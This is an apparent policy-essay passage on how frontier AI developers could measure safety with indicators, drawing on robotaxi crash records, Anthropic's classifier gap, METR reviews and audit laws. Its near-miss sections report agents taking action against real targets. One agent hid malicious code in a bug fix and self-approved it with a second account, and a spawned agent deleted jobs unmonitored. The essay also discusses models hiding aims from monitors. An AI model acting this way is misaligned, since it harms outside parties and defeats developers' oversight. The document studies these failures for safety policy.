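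A forecast solves this problem but is much harder to check, and Koopman and Kane's definition of a driving indicator would exclude it. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner points out that METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them because of the redactions. A company could therefore delay a decision by slightly lowering its forecast, or hasten one by raising it, without outsiders being able to tell.

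Forecasts in this area have also been poor. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's estimate was 1.9 times. If Anthropic had relied on forecasts like Greenblatt's, the "expect" part of the rule would have given no earlier warning than the measurements did. Forecasts should therefore be able to trigger a response early, but a low forecast should not cancel a response that the measurements support. The rule works this way because either observing or expecting a doubling is enough.

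Anthropic could make its forecasts checkable without revealing its research methods. It could publish a single ratio with a range and a date, such as an expected rate of 2.2 times the baseline, with a range of 1.7 to 3, for the six months to May 2027. Afterward, an outside evaluator with access to the internal scores could publish the actual ratio. After a few rounds, readers would know whether the company's forecasts tended to be too low. UL 4600 recommends the same kind of check between leading and lagging indicators. The check is possible here because faster research, unlike a biological attack, happens often enough to measure.

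Such a check would test Anthropic's predictions of speed, but not whether a doubling is the right point to act. It also depends on benchmarks that can still distinguish better models from worse ones. METR's October assessment noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, with models scoring too close to the maximum. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. If the benchmarks stop registering improvement, the measured rate of improvement will fall even if the true rate is rising, and the indicator will move away from its threshold when it should be crossing it.

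## A safeguard gap at Anthropic and the lack of crash-like data

An indicator can also stay within bounds because nobody records the failures. This happened at Anthropic with the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, the main safeguard in its ASL-3 protections. For about eleven months, the classifiers did not run on one large stream of conversations, a gap the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report.

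A simple indicator could have detected the gap almost immediately. The harm that the classifiers are meant to prevent is much harder to measure, because frontier AI has nothing like a crash record for it.

### Eleven months without classifiers

The gap was on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these conversations used a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so dangerous requests were neither stopped nor sent to a reviewer. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic released its first model with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admits that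 many vendors' screening could not have kept out the people it worries about.

Neither The Next Web nor Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains how Anthropic found the gap. The gap closed in the same month that an outside tip alerted the company to another failure on the same platforms, in which contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. Investigating one problem may have exposed the other, but neither account connects the two.

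To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous answers so the company can fix the problem. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a handful that could have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes, but no clear misuse.

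The red-teaming conversations deserved a closer look. Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors, and dangerous questions would have looked normal in that job. A review of 30 of the 378 conversations found no misuse, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with more than 30 bad conversations among the rest.

Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the reasoning is that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. But the contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so someone could have come back many times. Mowshowitz also points out that one answer might be enough for a person stuck on a single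 step.

Anthropic had published its February risk report while the gap was still open, without considering the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. It rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low. It now rates the risk at that time as low, and thinks that finding the gap makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us".

### An indicator for coverage

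The failed claim was that the classifiers run on every conversation with a model that needs them. A developer could monitor this claim by comparing the number of exchanges its models handle with the number the classifiers check. In the following reconstruction, the figure of 400,000 exchanges a day is the 133 million spread over eleven months, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Route to the model | Exchanges per day | Checked by the classifiers | Coverage |
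|---|---|---|---|
| Public products | 1,000,000,000 | 999,900,000 | 99.99% |
| Human feedback platforms | 400,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All routes | 1,000,400,000 | 999,900,000 | 99.95% |

With a threshold of 99.9%, a company-wide indicator would have missed the gap for all eleven months because the platforms carried so little of the traffic. A separate indicator for each route would have shown 0% for the affected routes on the first day.

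The indicator would have worked only if the developer got several details right:

- The count of exchanges must come from the servers that run the models, because the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled their logs. A count of classifier alerts would have stood at zero, which looks like good behaviour.
- The threshold must be a fixed level of coverage. An alarm for a sudden drop would never have sounded, because these platforms had no coverage to begin with.
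- The list of routes must also come from the servers. If Anthropic had taken it from the February risk report, it would have left out the human feedback platforms.
- Exempt traffic must count as unchecked until a named person has approved the exemption and its expected number of users. Otherwise the developer might have subtracted the contractors' traffic as "internal" and reported full coverage. An internal exemption with 50,000 outside users would have been hard to approve by accident.

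The developer could also test every route each day by sending a request that the classifiers should block. This would show whether the classifiers still block anything, since the counts only show whether they are running.

The developer would not need a record of injuries to act on this indicator, just as Waymo did not need one to act on its school bus violations. One unchecked route would refute the claim of full coverage. But full coverage would not show whether the classifiers are strict enough or how many attacks they prevent.

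### Why there is no crash record

Robotaxi companies can answer the equivalent questions by counting crashes, but frontier AI developers cannot count harms in the same way, most obviously because the worst ones have not happened.

Mowshowitz reports how Anthropic estimated the chance of a catastrophe from a newly designed biological weapon. Anthropic gave each capable group a 1–10% chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5–20% chance of release per decade. The product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. With ten groups, the total would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range Mowshowitz reports. Mowshowitz thinks even the top of the range is too low.

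A decade without a catastrophe would do little to settle the disagreement. Such a decade has a 98% chance of occurring under the highest estimate and a 99.995% chance under the lowest. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right should therefore raise their confidence in the lowest from 50% to only about 50.5%.

A single catastrophe would not start a useful data series either. Anthropic expects such an event to do at least ten times the damage of COVID-19. Any second event would involve different models, and it would happen under different conditions because governments and companies would have changed so much after the first.

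Even for less severe harms, there is no agreed unit of exposure. A mile is a rough measure of how much driving a car has done, but a conversation can be a question about cooking or several days of work by an agent. Developers could count users, tokens or hours of agents' work, but each unit would give a different ranking of how dangerous the models are.

Finally, investigators may never trace the harm to a model. A robotaxi that hits someone is normally still at the scene. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Investigators reading the conversations after an attack would also have trouble telling the two apart. They might not be able to get the conversations, and if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, there might be no record of them.

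### Reports of misuse

Companies do disclose some of the misuse they find. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. WDBO reported that the people and groups behind them range from spyware vendors to state-sponsored propagandists. Some sought help with research that could have led to biological weapons. In *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*, Zimmermann (2026) reports that Anthropic said no company had yet publicly shared evidence of this kind of potential misuse.

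The report is a useful warning because it shows that people are trying. It cannot be used to estimate a rate, because Anthropic selected notable cases rather than typical ones.

A full count would also depend on how hard the company looked. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after responding. It catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Since June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. Better detection makes the models safer, but it could also raise the number of known cases while the amount of misuse stayed the same.

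The number of flags is an even worse guide to how many conversations are harmful. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations include 100 harmful ones. The method would catch about 78 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Reviewers can still use the flags because each has a priority score, but a company could not treat their total like a count of crashes.

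### Near misses

Tests of AI agents provide better numbers because the testers know how many runs they did. In July 2026, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with internet access and some safeguards turned off. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a model took action against real targets in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, then used a second account to approve the change.

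Ten in 122 is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 14%. A developer could change the model or its instructions, repeat the challenge and see whether the rate falls. It would need about 550 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 4%. That is a lot of testing, but far less than the hundreds of millions of miles of driving needed to compare death rates.

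The rate applies only to that challenge. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) raised three other incidents in which the company's models had hacked outside companies without its knowledge. Mowshowitz puts these in the context of 141,006 test runs in which models had unintended access to the internet. Three in 141,006 is about one in 47,000, so the rate in AISI's challenge was nearly 4,000 times higher, but the tasks, the models and the definition of an incident all differed. Until developers agree on these, nobody can combine their near-miss data the way researchers combine data on crashes per mile.

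Developers also overlook near misses. Anthropic found its three only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July. Anthropic's routine monitoring sampled 0.2% of the kind of traffic in which the cyber incidents occurred. At that rate, an incident involving 100 calls to a model would have about an 18% chance of having at least one call checked.

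In another case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on sensitive computers, outside the company's monitoring. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company noticed the agents only because of the damage. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

### Incident databases and reporting laws

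Public databases cover more companies, but they depend largely on news coverage. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Readers cannot tell whether AI became more dangerous unless they know how much AI use and news coverage of AI grew that year. The database also mixes very different harms, such as deepfakes and chatbot failures, so its total is little help in checking any one safeguard.

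Reporting laws could fill some of the gaps. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

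- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

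This law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

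California's definition mostly requires serious harm, so the state should expect very few reports. The classifier gap would probably not qualify, because it caused no known injury and no model deceived anyone. The three hacking incidents probably would not either. NHTSA's crash reporting also leaves out near misses, but robotaxis crash often enough that the reports are still informative.

The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident. A company that took eleven months to notice a problem would still comply if it reported within 15 days of finding it. A duty to monitor coverage could reduce the delay far more than New York's shorter deadline, which would cut only 12 days.

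California has not yet had to publish any figures. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized, aggregated summary of the reports each year. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. If a summary lists no incidents, outsiders will not know whether the safeguards worked or the developers failed to notice problems.

### Should policy wait for real-world results?

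Some critics of AI regulation think lawmakers should put much less weight on harms that have not happened. In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that real-world results should govern policy, "not speculative fears". They point to two bills from 2017 that would have created national rules for driverless cars. Opponents warned that the public would become crash test dummies, and the bills failed. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer acknowledge that the bills would not have prevented all of these deaths, but think that less caution would have put driverless cars on the roads sooner and saved many lives.

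Delaying driverless cars does real harm, and Waymo's later record makes the fears of 2017 look exaggerated. But far fewer than 278,000 lives were at stake. If driverless cars had covered 1% of all miles in those years and halved the death rate on those miles, they would have saved about 1,400 people. Congress also had few real-world results to go by in 2017, because almost all the driverless miles that support the case for the cars came later. Those miles came from limited fleets that operated under state permits and had to report crashes.

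Frazier and Thierer want states to stop regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading AI models. Unless Congress created similar reporting duties, that would probably end the reporting that states require, which could provide some of the results Frazier and Thierer want to base policy on.

A more serious problem is that waiting to learn from the first event may be too late. Within weeks of the Cruise crash, which seriously injured one person, regulators had suspended the company's permits and Cruise had recalled all its driving systems. Learning about biological weapons the same way would mean accepting a catastrophe first.

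A defender of the R Street position could reply that this argument applies to almost any technology, since people can always imagine a catastrophe and no number of years without one would prove them wrong. The defender could add that deaths caused by the late arrival of a useful technology also go unrecorded. If regulators act on unrecorded harms from AI, they should also count the unrecorded harms from delaying it.

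That is a good reason to demand more evidence for expensive rules than for cheap ones. Anthropic estimates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, which implies that such an event would cost at least $10 trillion. At that cost, Anthropic's range for new biological weapons implies expected damage of $50 million to $20 billion a year. A daily check that the classifiers are running would be worthwhile even near the bottom of that range if it prevented a modest share of the risk. Even $20 billion a year might not justify a long halt to AI development, depending on the benefits it delayed.

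The R Street principle is also sound for the parts of a safety case that do produce results. Without waiting for an attack, regulators can find out whether safeguards are running, how long skilled testers take to get past them and how often agents break their instructions. If a company said its safeguards worked but hadn't collected these results, it would be speculating too.

### Which harms leave enough of a record

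| Harm or failure | Where the record comes from | Enough to recalibrate an indicator? |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard stops running | Server counts and daily test requests | Yes |
| An agent acts outside its instructions | Repeated tests and logs of internal use | Yes, for similar models and tasks |
| Criminals use a model in cyberattacks | The developer's conversations and the victims' systems | Yes for common attacks, if both sides share their records |
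| Someone seeks help with a biological weapon | Requests that the developer detects | Only for detection, not for the chance of an attack |
| A model hides its aims from its developer | Possibly nothing | No |

Cyberattacks are the most promising source of crash-like data because they happen repeatedly and can leave traces with both the developer and the victim. Zhang and colleagues describe how, in late 2025, suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude to try to break into roughly thirty organisations. Criminal groups and hacktivists now run similar campaigns.

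Comparing two incomplete lists of attacks can also give an estimate of how many are on neither. Suppose a developer detects 40 attacks in a year, victims independently report 50 that used the same model, and 20 attacks appear on both lists. The developer has detected 20 of the victims' 50, or 40%. If it detects the same share of all attacks, there were about 100 in total, and 30 of them are on neither list. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if the attacks that are easy for the developer to detect are also easy for victims to notice, which seems likely.

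A developer could check its risk model against the estimated total of attacks, much as Waymo could check a leading indicator against injuries. If the risk model predicted 20 attacks and the estimate was about 100, the developer would need stricter safeguards. The method works poorly for the largest attacks, which are too rare, and for AI models that people run on their own computers, because one of the two lists is missing.

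A model that hides its aims is at the other extreme. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that Anthropic's risk report treats a lack of evidence for secret misbehaviour as evidence that there is none. Developers can plant misbehaviour in tests and measure how often their monitors catch it, but this gives them a detection rate only for the kinds they thought to plant.

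When a developer detects requests for help with biological weapons, it can learn how people disguise their intentions and adjust its classifiers. It could also notice if such requests became more common. But it cannot learn from a blocked request whether the person would have built a weapon with the answer, so it cannot determine from these records how strict its safeguards need to be.

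## Independent review of which indicators are chosen

An independent reviewer who examines the choice of indicators may find a bad one even when no record of harm can reveal it. The reviewer can check whether a reading is correct, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the company is measuring the right things.

Anthropic's classifier gap shows how much it matters what a reviewer checks. If Anthropic had used a single company-wide indicator, a reviewer who recounted the exchanges would have confirmed the illustrative reading of 99.95%, above the 99.9% threshold, and found nothing wrong. Raising the threshold to 99.97% would have flagged a problem without showing where it was. A reviewer who asked why there was only one figure, instead of one for each route to the model, would have traced the problem to the contractors' platforms.

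### What UL 4600 asks of an assessor

UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, but its depth is limited. According to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), the assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and each claim can be traced to its evidence. Experts on the development team assess the technical substance.

The assessor can come from inside the company, although Mobility Engineering Technology reports that Koopman encourages developers to use an outside firm, such as TÜV or Intertek. UL revised the requirements on external and independent assessment in the second edition, published in 2022 after Koopman wrote these answers.

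The developer can keep the safety case private. The assessor's report covers how far the developer has met the standard, but not what the safety case contains, and the developer does not have to announce that it has passed. Koopman said that "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

The developer also keeps control of the most important decisions. Koopman and Widen explain that whoever creates the safety case is responsible for defining what "safe" means. An assessor can check that a limit of 0.5 buffer-zone entries per thousand miles exists and is linked to a claim, but it is mostly the developer's own experts who decide whether 0.5 is low enough.

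An assessor has more influence over what the developer measures. UL 4600's long lists of hazards give the assessor grounds to ask why a safety case leaves one out. But UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes these lists as non-exhaustive and says design teams should add to them. An audit for completeness can easily miss a hazard that the standard doesn't list and the developer hasn't thought of.

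Some safety advocates want the assessment to have more influence. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) has regulators ask whether a company's vehicles have passed a safety case audit by "competent and qualified independent auditors". Regulators with the power to keep the vehicles off the road would then take a failed audit into account.

### METR's review of the February risk report

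The most detailed public example in frontier AI is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In that section, published in February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

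Eleven employees chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the other five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. It told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

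Correcting the count leaves 15 employees who thought the threshold unlikely, which is still nearly everyone. The wording of the lowest answer is a more serious problem, because all 16 could have put the chance at 40% and still ticked the same box as people who thought it was zero.

METR also questioned whether Anthropic was measuring the right thing. Progress might speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction of research. A survey about replacing researchers could miss that acceleration.

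| METR's objection | What it concerns | How serious | In the updated review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | The reading | Significant | No |
| The report left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements | The reading | Minor | No |
| Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk | The reading | Minor | Yes |
| The lowest answer covered everything below 50% | The threshold | Significant | Yes |
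| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | The choice of indicator | Significant | Yes |
| The argument ignored acceleration short of full automation | The choice of indicator | Significant | Yes |
| Anthropic did not explain why AI research would give early warning for other fields | The choice of indicator | Significant | Yes |

The last column is there because METR wrote two reviews. The original assesses the report as it stood on 27 April 2026. The updated one allows for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, so it drops two objections. Anthropic could fix both by editing a few words, whereas the remaining objections called for a better survey or a better argument. METR published the reviews in May and recommends reading the original (METR, 2026). It had also written two versions of its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, for the same reason.

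METR advised Anthropic to survey more people, word the questions neutrally and offer an answer such as "<1% chance". It also recommended reporting "more leading indicators of AI progress", such as changes in algorithmic efficiency and in spending on the inputs to AI research. Anthropic's August report used leading indicators, including the one from which METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97, so the company may have taken this advice.

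METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but did not think the report had established this. If METR had relied only on the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 persuaded it, along with months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field of research. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed that the method was weak, and Anthropic might have used the same method again for a more dangerous model.

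Some of the reassuring evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, so it could not have informed the release decision. The review was also slow. METR began on 6 March and published in May. By then, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

### The terms of outside review

Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review under their nondisclosure agreement, and because the process was a pilot, it also had a general right to veto publication. It made no redactions and allowed METR to publish. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

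Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has better terms. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about how Anthropic treated them. They see everything in the risk report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they comment on whether Anthropic's redactions in the public version are reasonable. Anthropic asks for their findings within 30 days.

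Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and it should not be a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Trust gained the power to approve reviewers and to demand a review in version 3.2, on 29 April.

Unless the Trust demands one, a full review is required only when the risk report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions for themselves. The second condition makes review a substitute for disclosure. Under this rule, a company that disclosed everything but measured the wrong things would not need to have its report reviewed.

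The first condition is also uncertain in practice. When Anthropic declared its research threshold met in November, it did not identify a model that had crossed it. However, its planned measures for that threshold separately include outside review of its risk reports, so on a plain reading the report due by mid-February 2027 should be reviewed. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report and thought it should request one next time. METR reviewed the research section of the August report anyway.

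Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to review its compliance with the policy. Anthropic says the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer can establish whether a risk report came out on time, but not whether its indicators were good.

### How access changed during 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) relied on redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic and on other material. For the review published in May 2026, METR could also discuss internal evidence with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR saw the survey questions, but only summaries of the conversations with the five employees.

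METR had more freedom in a separate pilot. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested internal models and could read their written reasoning. It asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm, rather than starting from the companies' own thresholds. According to METR's posts, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

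A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents, as METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes. By the autumn, METR was interviewing Anthropic's staff and analysing internal data on the speed of research.

METR's greater access did not always give the public more information. In the spring pilot, METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. In the autumn, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

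METR gained access to OpenAI's internal models through the pilot and evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Both let outsiders take their own measurements, but neither was a review of whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the right thresholds.

### A proposal for frontier AI auditing

In January 2026, more than 40 researchers proposed a permanent system to replace these one-off agreements. Their paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), defines an audit as a review that uses confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The contributors include people from METR, SaferAI and UL Solutions, a testing company related to the body that publishes UL 4600, though not all contributors endorse every claim in the paper.

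The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 matches the best practice at the time of the proposal, and would be the baseline for frontier AI. At this end of the scale, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system.
- AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company.
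- AAL-3 would take still less on trust, but nobody can yet carry out such an audit.
- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

Under the proposal, auditors should be able to define their own metrics and criteria, "rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches". An auditor of the February report could then have asked for a measure of acceleration as part of the audit, whereas METR could only recommend one.

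Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. A major release or a serious incident would prompt a new review, and automated checks would monitor anything that changes quickly. This would suit the classifiers, since an annual audit could leave a gap open for months.

### The Illinois law

Illinois now requires independent audits of frontier developers, though for a narrower purpose. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July, making Illinois the first state with such a requirement. The California and New York laws do not require independent audits, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms.

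The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Each developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read those documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

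The auditor assesses compliance with the section of the Act on safety frameworks. Under that section, a company must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". A company that set a threshold far too high could still pass the audit if it followed its framework. The recommendations under the Act also concern how the company can better ensure compliance, not how it could choose better thresholds.

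Cooley reads the requirement more broadly and expects that companies will have to substantiate their judgements about model safety and show that their safeguards work. The text only partly supports this reading, because it requires the auditor to describe compliance and give a detailed assessment of internal controls.

Still, two provisions could let an auditor do more than check procedures. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. An auditor who had the unredacted figures could therefore question whether a company had reported a reading fairly. Companies must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. If a recognised standard listed indicators that developers should track, an auditor could ask why a company had left some out.

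Auditing compliance is useful in itself. A careful audit of internal controls might have found Anthropic's classifier gap without anyone deciding which indicators were best.

### Obstacles to a deeper review

Few people are qualified to do this work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) points out that the 2028 start date leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. METR's autumn study took two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, or just over half a year of one person's work, and covered one threshold at one company. At that rate, examining five thresholds at each of ten companies every year would take about 26 full-time reviewers.

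That is not many people for an industry of this size, but they need very different skills. METR did not closely examine whether AI research is a good early warning for other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations form consortia or subcontract, and they call for an accreditation programme. Anthropic's policy already allows the company to divide a report among several reviewers.

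Companies also have good reasons for secrecy, since details of how they train models could help competitors or attackers. Auditors can protect this information by using secure reading rooms and signing confidentiality agreements, but the public then has to trust the auditors. Companies have less reason to hide which indicators they chose than to hide the readings. A company could disclose that it tracks algorithmic efficiency, and what result would make it act, without revealing how efficient its algorithms are or how it improved them. It might still need to keep the questions in some tests private so that nobody trains a model on them.

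Disclosure also carries legal risk. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, which gives companies a reason to prefer auditors who ask narrow questions.

Payment strengthens this preference. Illinois forbids companies from making an auditor's fee depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the company still chooses the auditor and can hire a more lenient one the following year. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to prevent this. They also propose waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, research into other ways of paying auditors, and a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the accountants of American public companies. METR takes no fees, though its free use of Anthropic's models is still a benefit from the company it reviews.

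The hardest problem is that auditors have no settled standard to apply. Illinois tells them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing risk reports. Without a standard, an auditor who rejects a company's indicators may only be substituting their own opinions for the company's.

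UL 4600 suggests a partial answer, because it requires developers to address a long list of hazards but doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. A similar list for AI could include questions such as how a company would detect research speeding up before it is fully automated, or how it knows that its safeguards cover every route to a model. The company would have to name an indicator or explain why it didn't need one, and an auditor could judge whether the explanation was adequate.

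A list of indicators would not show where to set the thresholds, and auditors, like the companies, have no equivalent of a crash record to consult. They could still test some of their advice. If an auditor recommended tracking spending on research and the company preferred a staff survey, the company could record both for a year and compare them with the measured rate of progress to see which gave the earlier warning. Nobody could run the same comparison for indicators of a biological attack. That choice would remain a matter of judgement, but the auditor making it would at least be independent of the company selling the model.
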